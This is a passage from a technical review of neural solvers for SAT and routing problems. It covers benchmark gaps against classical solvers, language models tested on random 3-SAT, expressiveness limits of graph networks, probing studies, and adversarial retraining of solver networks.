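| Steiner tree | 0.00% | 14.00% | 8.29% | 0.50% | 13.10% | 5.82% |

In FrontierCO, no network beat the classical solver on any of the 16 sets. LEHD, a network that builds a tour city by city, had a reported gap of 0.72% on a standard TSP test, but its gap in FrontierCO was 10% on the easy set and 77% on the hard set.

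LEHD runs its network once for every city it adds to a tour, and the hard maps have between 10,000 and 10 million cities, so it returned no tour at all for some of them. The 77% therefore doesn't describe a typical tour. If the gap on the other maps was about 30%, LEHD must have failed on roughly two thirds of the hard maps. All three networks for facility location had the same gap of 55.35% on the hard set. They all guide the choices of an exact solver, so the figure probably reflects what that solver found before the networks could make a difference.

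Feng and colleagues also compared quick versions of several solvers on individual maps from TSPLIB. The diffusion model DIFUSCO had a gap of 28% on a map with 1,400 cities, 3% on one with 15,112, and 30% on one with 14,051. Size cannot explain this pattern, so the layout of the cities must matter a great deal. LKH-3 stayed within 2.3% on every map and never took more than five seconds.

The Steiner tree experiments point to a weakness that different training data may not fix. Feng and colleagues trained two GNNs to predict which extra nodes the best tree passes through, one on instances whose nodes are points on a flat map and the other on instances without such a layout. The first learned quickly, but the second made no progress, even though it was training on the kind of instance it had to solve. The researchers conclude that GNNs rely on local patterns, which are common in flat maps.

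"Hard" in these sets means hard for classical solvers, but good solutions to such instances can still be easy to find. In job-shop scheduling, the networks' gaps were much smaller on the hard set than on the easy one.

### Language models that answer directly

Unlike small trained networks, language models read a formula as text and were not trained on a million labelled formulas from a single generator. Results about those networks, including the theorems on data generators, do not carry over, so researchers have to test language models separately. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) proposes testing them on random 3-SAT, because the clause ratio lets researchers control how hard the formulas are.

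Zhang and colleagues tested 12 language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, o1 and o3-mini, four versions of Anthropic's Claude and two DeepSeek models. One experiment used formulas with 75 variables and clause-to-variable ratios from 3.5 to 5.5. Most of the models answered "satisfiable" almost every time, so their accuracy was nearly perfect at a ratio of 3.5 and close to zero from 5.0 upwards. Only GPT-5 answered "satisfiable" steadily less often as the ratio rose, though its rate fell far more gradually than the true share of satisfiable formulas.

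Zhang and colleagues then used matched pairs, as the SR generator does. They made each unsatisfiable formula satisfiable with one small edit, such as negating a literal. A model gets credit only if it is right about both formulas in a pair. Always giving the same answer scores 0%, and guessing at random scores 25% on average.

With 25 variables, GPT-5 got 79% of the pairs right, while most models without special training in step-by-step reasoning got less than 20%. With 50 variables, GPT-5's score fell to 35%, but only about a fifth of its runs finished in time. That score is therefore based on roughly 14 of the 70 pairs and could easily be off by more than ten percentage points.

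GPT-5 did well on 2-SAT formulas, which have two literals per clause, with up to 50 variables. A simple algorithm can solve these formulas in time proportional to their length, so the model could evidently keep track of 50 variables when the problem required little search. Comparing these results with those on 3-SAT does not fully isolate the effect of search, because 2-SAT formulas near their threshold also have far fewer clauses than 3-SAT formulas near theirs.

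These results are for models from 2025 and earlier, which newer ones have replaced. The models also worked through each formula in text. A model that can run code could pass the same formula to MiniSat, which would solve it almost instantly.

### Language models that write solvers

In FrontierCO, Feng and colleagues had language models write programs to solve the instances instead of solving them directly. They used three methods, FunSearch, Self-Refine and ReEvo. In each, the model writes a program, receives the program's results on a small set of practice instances, and tries to improve it over 64 rounds. The best program then runs on the test instances. For Self-Refine, the model was OpenAI's o4-mini.

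These programs had smaller gaps than the best network on 11 of the 16 sets. They also did slightly better than the classical solver on two sets, with gaps of 1.30% against 1.51% on easy independent set problems and 6.52% against 6.74% on hard vehicle routing problems. Both differences are small compared with the variation between instances, so it is safer to call them ties.

Most of the programs combine well-known techniques, such as simulated annealing, instead of introducing new ones. They are classical algorithms, so a GNN's bottlenecks don't explain their failures, but they can still be poorly suited to the test instances. The practice instances for the p-median problem had 500 possible sites, while the hard ones had between 10,510 and 498,378. The programs' average gaps on the hard instances were over 70%, and on some they ran out of time or memory before finding a valid solution.

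Results also varied widely between problems. On hard TSP maps, the best program had a gap of 32%, even though the TSP is closely related to vehicle routing. Feng and colleagues think the models can recombine known heuristics but cannot reliably predict which combination will work on large instances. Their conclusion applies to the models they tested, and a newer model that could run its programs on larger instances might well do better.

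### When a shift is a fair test

As with attacks, whether a shift is a fair test depends on the breadth of the claim being tested. A delivery company that plans routes in one city can train on last year's routes and test on this year's, because it doesn't need the network to work on circuit boards.

Classical solvers are often specialised too. Survey propagation, a method for random formulas, assumes that the formula's graph has few short loops, so it does poorly on small formulas and improves as they grow. Even FMS uses a different setting for 4-SAT than for 3-SAT. Researchers don't generally consider these algorithms failures for having a limited range, so it would be inconsistent to demand a wider range from a network.

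Tests on larger instances are harder to dismiss as unfair, because a network would be most useful on large instances. Classical solvers already handle most small ones in a fraction of a second. But Skenderi and colleagues report that NeuroSAT and QuerySAT can train in a reasonable time only on formulas with up to about 256 variables, so using them on formulas with thousands of variables depends on their ability to generalise to larger sizes.

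Users have less reason than researchers to test near the satisfiability threshold. Few applications produce random formulas, so a failure near the threshold may have no practical consequences. But simple methods already solve random formulas far below the threshold, so a high score on those gives no reason to use a network.

FrontierCO's comparison puts the networks at a disadvantage. The networks were trained on synthetic instances, while many of the test instances have been public for decades, so the designers of classical solvers could use them to improve their algorithms. Feng and colleagues reply that training and test data normally differ in practice. That is true for a user who has no past instances to train on, but for one who has thousands, a fairer test would train the networks on some of them and hold back the rest.

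## What the failures show and what retraining repairs

A solver that fails an attack or an out-of-distribution test has not learned to solve the problem in general, but the failure alone is not enough to identify the cause. The network may have learned a shortcut, its architecture may be unable to represent the right answer, it may have run too few rounds of computation, or its training data may have contained too few instances of the relevant type.

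Geisler and colleagues suspect that NeuroSAT is fragile because its training data cover an easier subproblem, contain spurious features, or both, but they say the cause could also be a lack of expressive power. Retraining helped only a little, and they took the remaining failures as a sign that the model lacks expressive power.

### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers can test each explanation by changing one thing and checking whether the failures become rarer.

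| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Alter the suspected feature but not the correct answer | The solver's answers follow the feature |
| Limited expressive power | Train the same network on the instances it gets wrong | It cannot fit even these training instances |
| Too little computation | Run the trained network for more rounds or from more starting points | Failures become rarer without retraining |
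| Missing training data | Add instances of the missing type | Failures become rarer on new instances of that type, while more data of the old type does not help |

The explanations overlap. A network often learns a shortcut because the shortcut gives correct answers on its training data, so adding data can fix a shortcut as well as a gap in coverage. Altering the feature that the shortcut relies on helps to tell the two apart, but researchers first have to guess what that feature is. A network's failure to fit its training instances doesn't prove that the architecture is too limited, because the training procedure may have failed on a task that the architecture could handle.

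Some of this evidence exists for NeuroSAT. Geisler and colleagues found that random edits of the same types and number as the attack's lowered accuracy only from 89.1% to 86.4%, while the attack lowered it to 50.0%. When edits were limited to 1% of the literals, they had to draw an average of over 1,200 random versions of a satisfiable formula to find one as damaging as the attack's.

An attack that changed just 0.2% of the literals, about two in a formula with a thousand, brought accuracy on satisfiable formulas below 50%. Two edits barely change a count over the whole formula, so this result fits better with a search that a few well-chosen edits can disrupt than with a crude shortcut that adds up many small counts. The gap between random and chosen edits is compatible with the shortcut too, because random edits would mostly cancel out, while an attack can choose edits that all push the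 total the same way.

Harder formulas do not explain all the failures either. When the attack deleted literals from unsatisfiable formulas with 50 to 100 variables, the classical solver Glucose's average time fell from 0.19 to 0.03 milliseconds. Yet attacks that delete literals made NeuroSAT answer wrongly about 30% of the time. On satisfiable formulas, Glucose took about as long as before. MiniSat's average rose from 0.10 to 0.14 milliseconds, but its times varied widely.

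Some of the errors probably come from too little computation. On unaltered satisfiable formulas, NeuroSAT typically reached its answer after about 15 of its 26 rounds. On attacked ones, it seldom answered "satisfiable", and when it did, it needed more rounds. This fits Mojžíšek and colleagues' finding that extra rounds and random restarts help similar networks on unaltered formulas.

### Two formulas that look the same to a GNN

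For some formulas, mathematics can settle whether a GNN has enough expressive power. *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability*, by Peltonen and Wattenhofer, gives a small example with three variables:

$$(x_1 \lor \neg x_3) \land (\neg x_1 \lor x_3) \land (x_1 \lor x_2) \land (\neg x_1 \lor \neg x_2) \land (x_2 \lor x_3) \land (\neg x_2 \lor \neg x_3)$$

The first two clauses require $x_1$ and $x_3$ to be equal, the next two require $x_1$ and $x_2$ to differ, and the last two require $x_2$ and $x_3$ to differ. Setting $x_1$ and $x_3$ to true and $x_2$ to false satisfies all six. Now replace the last two clauses with

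$$(x_2 \lor \neg x_3) \land (\neg x_2 \lor x_3),$$

which require $x_2$ and $x_3$ to be equal. All three variables would then have to be equal, but $x_1$ and $x_2$ still have to differ, so the new formula is unsatisfiable.

In both formulas, every clause contains two literals and every literal appears in two clauses. Suppose a GNN gives all the literals the same starting embedding and does the same for the clauses. In the first round, every clause receives two identical messages, so the clauses remain identical. Every literal then receives two identical messages from its clauses and one from its negation, so the literals remain identical too. This repeats in every later round, in both formulas. The network therefore gives both formulas the same answer, whatever its weights and however many rounds it runs. Random starting embeddings would make the literals and clauses distinguishable, but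 the answer could then depend on the random numbers.

The Weisfeiler-Leman (WL) test turns this reasoning into a procedure. It first gives similar nodes the same colour, then repeatedly recolours each node according to its current colour and its neighbours' colours, until no group of same-coloured nodes splits further. A standard GNN that starts from the same information must give nodes of the same colour the same embedding.

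Peltonen and Wattenhofer consider formulas in which every clause has three literals and every literal appears in three clauses. The test cannot distinguish any two such formulas with the same number of variables, although deciding whether such a formula is satisfiable is NP-complete.

### More powerful tests

Higher-order versions of the test colour groups of $k$ nodes instead of single nodes, and some GNNs imitate them. These GNNs can distinguish more graphs, but they need much more computation because the number of groups grows quickly. For example, a graph with 1,000 nodes has a billion ordered groups of three.

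Peltonen and Wattenhofer prove that no fixed group size is enough. For arbitrarily large $n$, there are a satisfiable and an unsatisfiable formula, each with at most three literals per clause, that the test on groups of $n$ nodes cannot distinguish. The numbers of variables and clauses grow only in proportion to $n$, so the required group size can grow in proportion to the formula's size.

The proof encodes a puzzle about a graph, which is to give every edge a direction so that every node has an even number of outgoing edges. Each edge is outgoing at exactly one end, so the nodes' outgoing edges add up to the total number of edges, which must be even for a solution to exist. A triangle has three edges, so it has no solution. A square has a solution in which two opposite corners have two outgoing edges each and the other corners have none. Any connected graph with an even number of edges has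 a solution.

The other formula twists one edge, so that it is outgoing at both ends or at neither. In the square, the three ordinary edges contribute three and the twisted edge contributes two or zero, so the total is odd and the puzzle has no solution. The proof uses much larger graphs that stay mostly connected unless they lose many nodes. Comparing small groups of nodes in these graphs doesn't reveal the twist, because whether the total is even or odd depends on the whole graph.

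Two formulas can remain indistinguishable even after a solver sets a few variables. Suppose the test on groups of $k$ nodes cannot distinguish them, with $k$ at least 4. If the solver sets up to $\lfloor k/2 \rfloor - 1$ variables in one formula, there is a matching choice in the other that leaves the basic test unable to tell them apart. For $k = 10$, the limit is four variables. This result limits networks that set variables one at a time, using a standard GNN to choose each step.

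These limits do not follow from the NP-completeness of SAT. A program can solve the edge puzzle by counting edges, yet the tests fail on the corresponding formulas. Conversely, satisfiability is still NP-complete for formulas whose graphs can be drawn without crossing edges, but the test on groups of four nodes tells all of those formulas apart.

### Random and competition formulas

To find out how often the limit matters in practice, Peltonen and Wattenhofer ran the basic test on satisfiable formulas. They then added clauses that force literals of the same colour to share a truth value, and checked whether the formula was still satisfiable. If it was not, no standard GNN can output a satisfying assignment for the original formula, because the network would have to give different values to literals it cannot distinguish.

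Random formulas almost always passed, usually after three or four rounds. In about 40% of them, every literal ended up with its own colour. The only failures were in two families that encode graph problems, at rates of 2.0% and 0.3%.

Results were very different for formulas from the annual SAT competitions. Only 234 of 448 passed, and 38 of the 69 families included at least one failure. All 11 formulas about circuit multipliers failed, as did 23 of 42 from cryptography. But the competitions also include puzzles designed to be difficult, such as a grid-colouring problem with a very regular structure, so the overall failure rate of 48% is not an estimate for industrial formulas alone.

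An inability to distinguish literals is therefore unlikely to explain NeuroSAT's failures on random formulas, but it could plausibly explain failures on formulas from applications. Passing the WL test is necessary but not sufficient, because a network may distinguish every literal and still be too small to compute the right value for each. Geisler and colleagues may mean this broader limit, which the WL test cannot detect, when they speak of a lack of expressiveness.

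### What routing networks encode

In *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied the embeddings inside three routing solvers, AM, POMO and LEHD, which build a tour city by city. They used linear probes, simple models that predict a property of the map from a weighted sum of the numbers in the embeddings. If a probe predicts a property accurately, the embeddings contain it in an easily readable form.

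One probe predicted the distance between the current city and an unvisited one. It explained 94% of the variation in distance on 20-city maps when given LEHD's final embeddings, compared with 25% for AM's and 20% for POMO's. When the probe could also use products of pairs of numbers in the embeddings, the figures for AM and POMO rose to 93% and 79%. But with products, the probe already explained 71% from AM's starting embeddings, which contain little more than the coordinates, so AM and POMO may have added only modestly to the distance information in their starting embeddings.

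A more revealing probe tried to distinguish connections in the shortest tour from those a nearest-city rule would choose. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random correct connection above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe scored about 0.5 on the starting embeddings, even with products, but on the final embeddings it scored 0.76 for AM and POMO and 0.86 for LEHD. The networks therefore compute information that could steer them away from the nearest city when it is the wrong choice. This is evidence against the simplest shortcut explanation, that they have only learned to pick nearby cities.

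A probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it, so Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of LEHD's final embedding, which has 128 numbers per city. Setting two of those numbers to zero raised the optimality gap on 100-city maps from 0.57% to 60.43%. Keeping only those two raised it to just 0.65% on the same maps, and from 3.17% to 3.56% on 1,000-city maps.

LEHD's last step turns each embedding into a single score for choosing the next city, so a few numbers are enough at that point. Earlier layers do most of the computation that produces those numbers. Needing only a few numbers at the end therefore doesn't show that LEHD follows a simple rule based on two factors.

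The probes relied on the same two numbers in LEHD at 20 and 100 cities, while the most important numbers in AM and POMO changed. Zhang and colleagues link this consistency to LEHD's better generalisation. They tested the idea by retraining LEHD with a penalty for using more numbers. A weak penalty reduced the gap at 1,000 cities to 2.87%, and on TSPLIB from 5.26% to 4.94%, but the strongest penalty raised the TSPLIB gap to 8.61%. All these networks were trained on uniform 100-city maps, so the tests used unseen sizes and layouts. However, the gains are small and depend on the setting.

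Probing attacked maps could help locate the cause of a failure. If a probe could still identify the right connections on a map where the solver chose the wrong ones, the problem would lie in how the network uses its embeddings.

### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

Retraining an image classifier to resist attacks often makes it worse on ordinary images. Geisler and colleagues claim that a sufficiently expressive solver can avoid this trade-off if the labels stay correct, and they support the claim with a short argument about average losses.

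Let $R(f)$ be the average loss of a solver $f$ on unaltered instances, and $R_{\text{adv}}(f)$ its average loss when an attacker picks the worst permitted version of each instance. The attacker may also leave an instance unaltered, so

$$R(f) \le R_{\text{adv}}(f).$$

If some network in the model class has an adversarial loss of zero, then any network in the class that minimises $R_{\text{adv}}$ does too. By the inequality, its ordinary loss is also zero, so training for robustness would not reduce accuracy.

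The argument depends on the class containing a perfect network. Geisler and colleagues make this assumption "without loss of generality", but the conclusion can fail without it. Suppose the class contains only two networks. One is right on 90% of ordinary instances and 50% of attacked ones, and the other is right on 85% of ordinary instances and 70% of attacked ones. Choosing the more robust network then lowers accuracy on ordinary instances by five percentage points, even though all the labels are correct.

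There are good reasons to doubt that a perfect network for satisfiability exists. A standard GNN with identical starting embeddings must be wrong about one of the two three-variable formulas, so its loss cannot be zero on data that include both. A network is also unlikely to be right about formulas of every size. If it were, and its number of rounds grew only polynomially with the size of the formula, it would be a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT and would prove that P = NP. For formulas of limited size that the network can distinguish, a perfect network may exist, but it could be far too large to train.

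Correct labels stop training from rewarding wrong answers, but a network with limited capacity may still have to give up accuracy on some instances to gain it on others.

### Fine-tuning NeuroSAT on attacked formulas

Geisler and colleagues trained NeuroSAT on 50,000 formulas for 60 passes through the data, then for 10 more in which 5% of the formulas were attacked versions. For satisfiable formulas, they lowered the attack's budget from 5% of the literals to 1% because more severe attacks made the network worse. As a control, they trained another network on 10% more formulas, none of them attacked. The table shows the share of correct answers.

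| Test formulas | Original | More data | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–40 variables, unaltered | 89.1% | 89.1% | 89.6% |
| 10–40 variables, random edits | 86.4% | 86.3% | 87.3% |
| 10–40 variables, attack | 50.0% | 49.6% | 54.0% |
| 50–100 variables, unaltered | 81.1% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| 50–100 variables, attack | 39.4% | 37.9% | 44.4% |
| 100–300 variables, unaltered | 64.4% | 65.3% | 67.0% |
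| UNI3SAT | 86.0% | 85.1% | 86.9% |
| SATLIB | 66.1% | 66.2% | 63.7% |

Fine-tuning improved accuracy both with and without attacks. But the attack had lowered accuracy by 39 percentage points on formulas with 10 to 40 variables, and fine-tuning recovered only four of those points. Under attack, the retrained network did only slightly better than a program that always answers "unsatisfiable", which scores 50% on a balanced set.

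Training on more ordinary data did not improve accuracy under attack, while training on attacked formulas improved it a little, so the lack of attacked formulas in the original training data explains part of the problem. The small improvement on unaltered formulas may be partly due to longer training, since fine-tuning added about 17% to the number of training steps and the larger dataset added only 10%.

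The test attacks used the same types of edit as the training attacks, but with a larger budget for satisfiable formulas. The larger formulas and the two public collections, UNI3SAT and SATLIB, were not in the training data. Accuracy on SATLIB fell by 2.4 points after fine-tuning, but this could be chance, because results varied between training runs by about ±3.1 points for the original network and ±1.9 for the fine-tuned one.

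### Retraining routing solvers

Retraining worked much better for POMO. Zhou and colleagues used a gradient-based attack to move the cities on a map. POMO learns from the lengths of its own tours, so retraining it on the altered maps requires no labels.

The table shows average optimality gaps for solvers trained on 100-city maps. Plain retraining uses only attacked maps. Mixed retraining adds ordinary maps and gives more weight to hard ones. Collaborative training is the method Zhou and colleagues propose.

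| Solver | Ordinary maps | Attacked maps | New layouts | 200 cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original POMO | 0.144% | 35.803% | 0.471% | 1.658% |
| Plain retraining, one copy | 0.365% | 0.330% | 0.640% | 2.667% |
| Plain retraining, three copies | 0.255% | 0.243% | 0.508% | 2.362% |
| Mixed retraining, three copies | 0.135% | 0.316% | 0.204% | 1.414% |
| Collaborative training, three copies | 0.118% | 0.217% | 0.193% | 1.383% |

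A single retrained copy of the network reduced the gap on attacked maps from 35.8% to 0.33%. Limited expressive power therefore can't explain the original failure, because the same architecture could handle these maps after retraining. Either the training data lacked maps of this type, or the network had learned a shortcut that worked only on uniform maps.

The same copy became worse on ordinary maps, new layouts and larger maps, so learning to resist this attack did not make it a better solver in general. Zhou and colleagues attribute the trade-off mainly to limited capacity, since using more copies reduced it. But the choice of training maps seems to matter more, and much of the apparent conflict between accuracy and robustness may come from leaving ordinary maps out of retraining. With three copies in both cases, mixed retraining brought the gap on ordinary maps down to 0.135%, compared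 with 0.255% for plain retraining.

Collaborative training starts with three copies of POMO. At each step, it creates maps by attacking each copy separately, and creates more by repeatedly attacking whichever copy is currently best. Another network then selects the ordinary and attacked maps for each copy to train on. During testing, all three copies solve every map and the solver keeps the shortest tour.

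This gave the best results in every column, but the comparison with the original POMO on ordinary maps is uneven because three attempts take three times as much computation. Keeping the best of three would also help the original network if its copies differed. For the attacked test maps, the researchers used the same attack as in training but generated new maps against each retrained solver. The new layouts and the 200-city maps did not appear in training.

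*Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, by Liu, Wu and colleagues, uses a similar method for problems with several objectives, such as tours with two different costs. Users may weigh the costs differently, so a solver has to produce a set of tours with different trade-offs. The researchers score this set by its hypervolume, which measures how large a range of cost combinations its tours match or beat. The gap is how far the set's hypervolume falls below that of a reference set from the classical solver LKH.

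They attacked each original solver once to create a fixed pool of about 10,000 hard maps. They then continued training on equal shares of hard and new uniform maps, concentrating on the compromises between costs the solver handled worst. On clustered maps with 100 cities and two costs, the gap fell from 1.40% to 0.06% for the solver PMOCO and from 1.19% to 0.57% for the solver EMNH. On uniform maps with 200 cities, PMOCO's gap fell only from 2.29% to 2.17%.

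The clustered and larger maps were new to the solvers, so the improvement on them is evidence of better generalisation. But Liu and colleagues did not attack the retrained solvers again, so they did not measure resistance to new attacks. They also compared the retrained solvers with the original ones, which had not had the extra training. A control trained for equally long on uniform maps would show how much the hard maps contributed.

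None of these retraining experiments used a different type of attack for the final test. A network may learn to recognise the maps or formulas that one attack tends to produce. Retraining can also make the gradient less useful to the attacker without removing the network's weaknesses. A gradient-free search, such as the simulated annealing that Lu and colleagues used against routing solvers, would help check for both problems.

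### Training on formulas that match a benchmark

Attacked instances can fill gaps in the training data, and so can formulas from a generator that imitates the statistics of a target benchmark. Gal and colleagues trained a GNN on up to 10,000 formulas from such a generator and tested it on random 3-SAT formulas from G4SATBench.

With 10,000 training formulas, the network classified 64.0% of the easy test formulas correctly. A version without a component that measures how far each clause is from being satisfied scored 60.5%. The test set has only 200 formulas, so the difference is seven formulas and could be due to chance. Both scores are far below the 96% or more that NeuroSAT reached after training on the benchmark's own generators, although the networks and training sets were different.

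The planted contradictions may have limited the transfer. They almost never occur in the benchmark, so a program that looked only for them would call nearly every benchmark formula satisfiable and score about 50%. The network scored 64.0%, so it must have learned something else as well. Gal and colleagues acknowledge that networks trained on generated formulas may overfit to regularities of the generator. Comparing the benchmark score with the network's accuracy on new generated formulas would help show whether this network did.

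Training on formulas that matched the benchmark's statistics appeared to help. Accuracy stayed near 50% when the formulas came from a generic generator, no matter how many were used. But that generator also inserted contradictions differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of matching the statistics.

Adding 40,000 generated formulas to the benchmark's own training set also helped a little. In easy satisfiable formulas, the share of clauses that the network's assignments satisfied rose from 94.3% to 95.1%. A random assignment would satisfy 87.5%. In a formula with 120 clauses, the improvement would cut the unsatisfied clauses from about seven to six, which still leaves the formula unsolved.

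The network had not trained on formulas from the benchmark's generator, although its training formulas imitated the benchmark's statistics. Gal and colleagues also trained networks only on imitations of 3-SAT formulas and tested them on SR formulas, whose statistics the imitations were not made to match. The share of satisfied clauses generally rose with more training data. Gal and colleagues did not test any of the networks against attacks.
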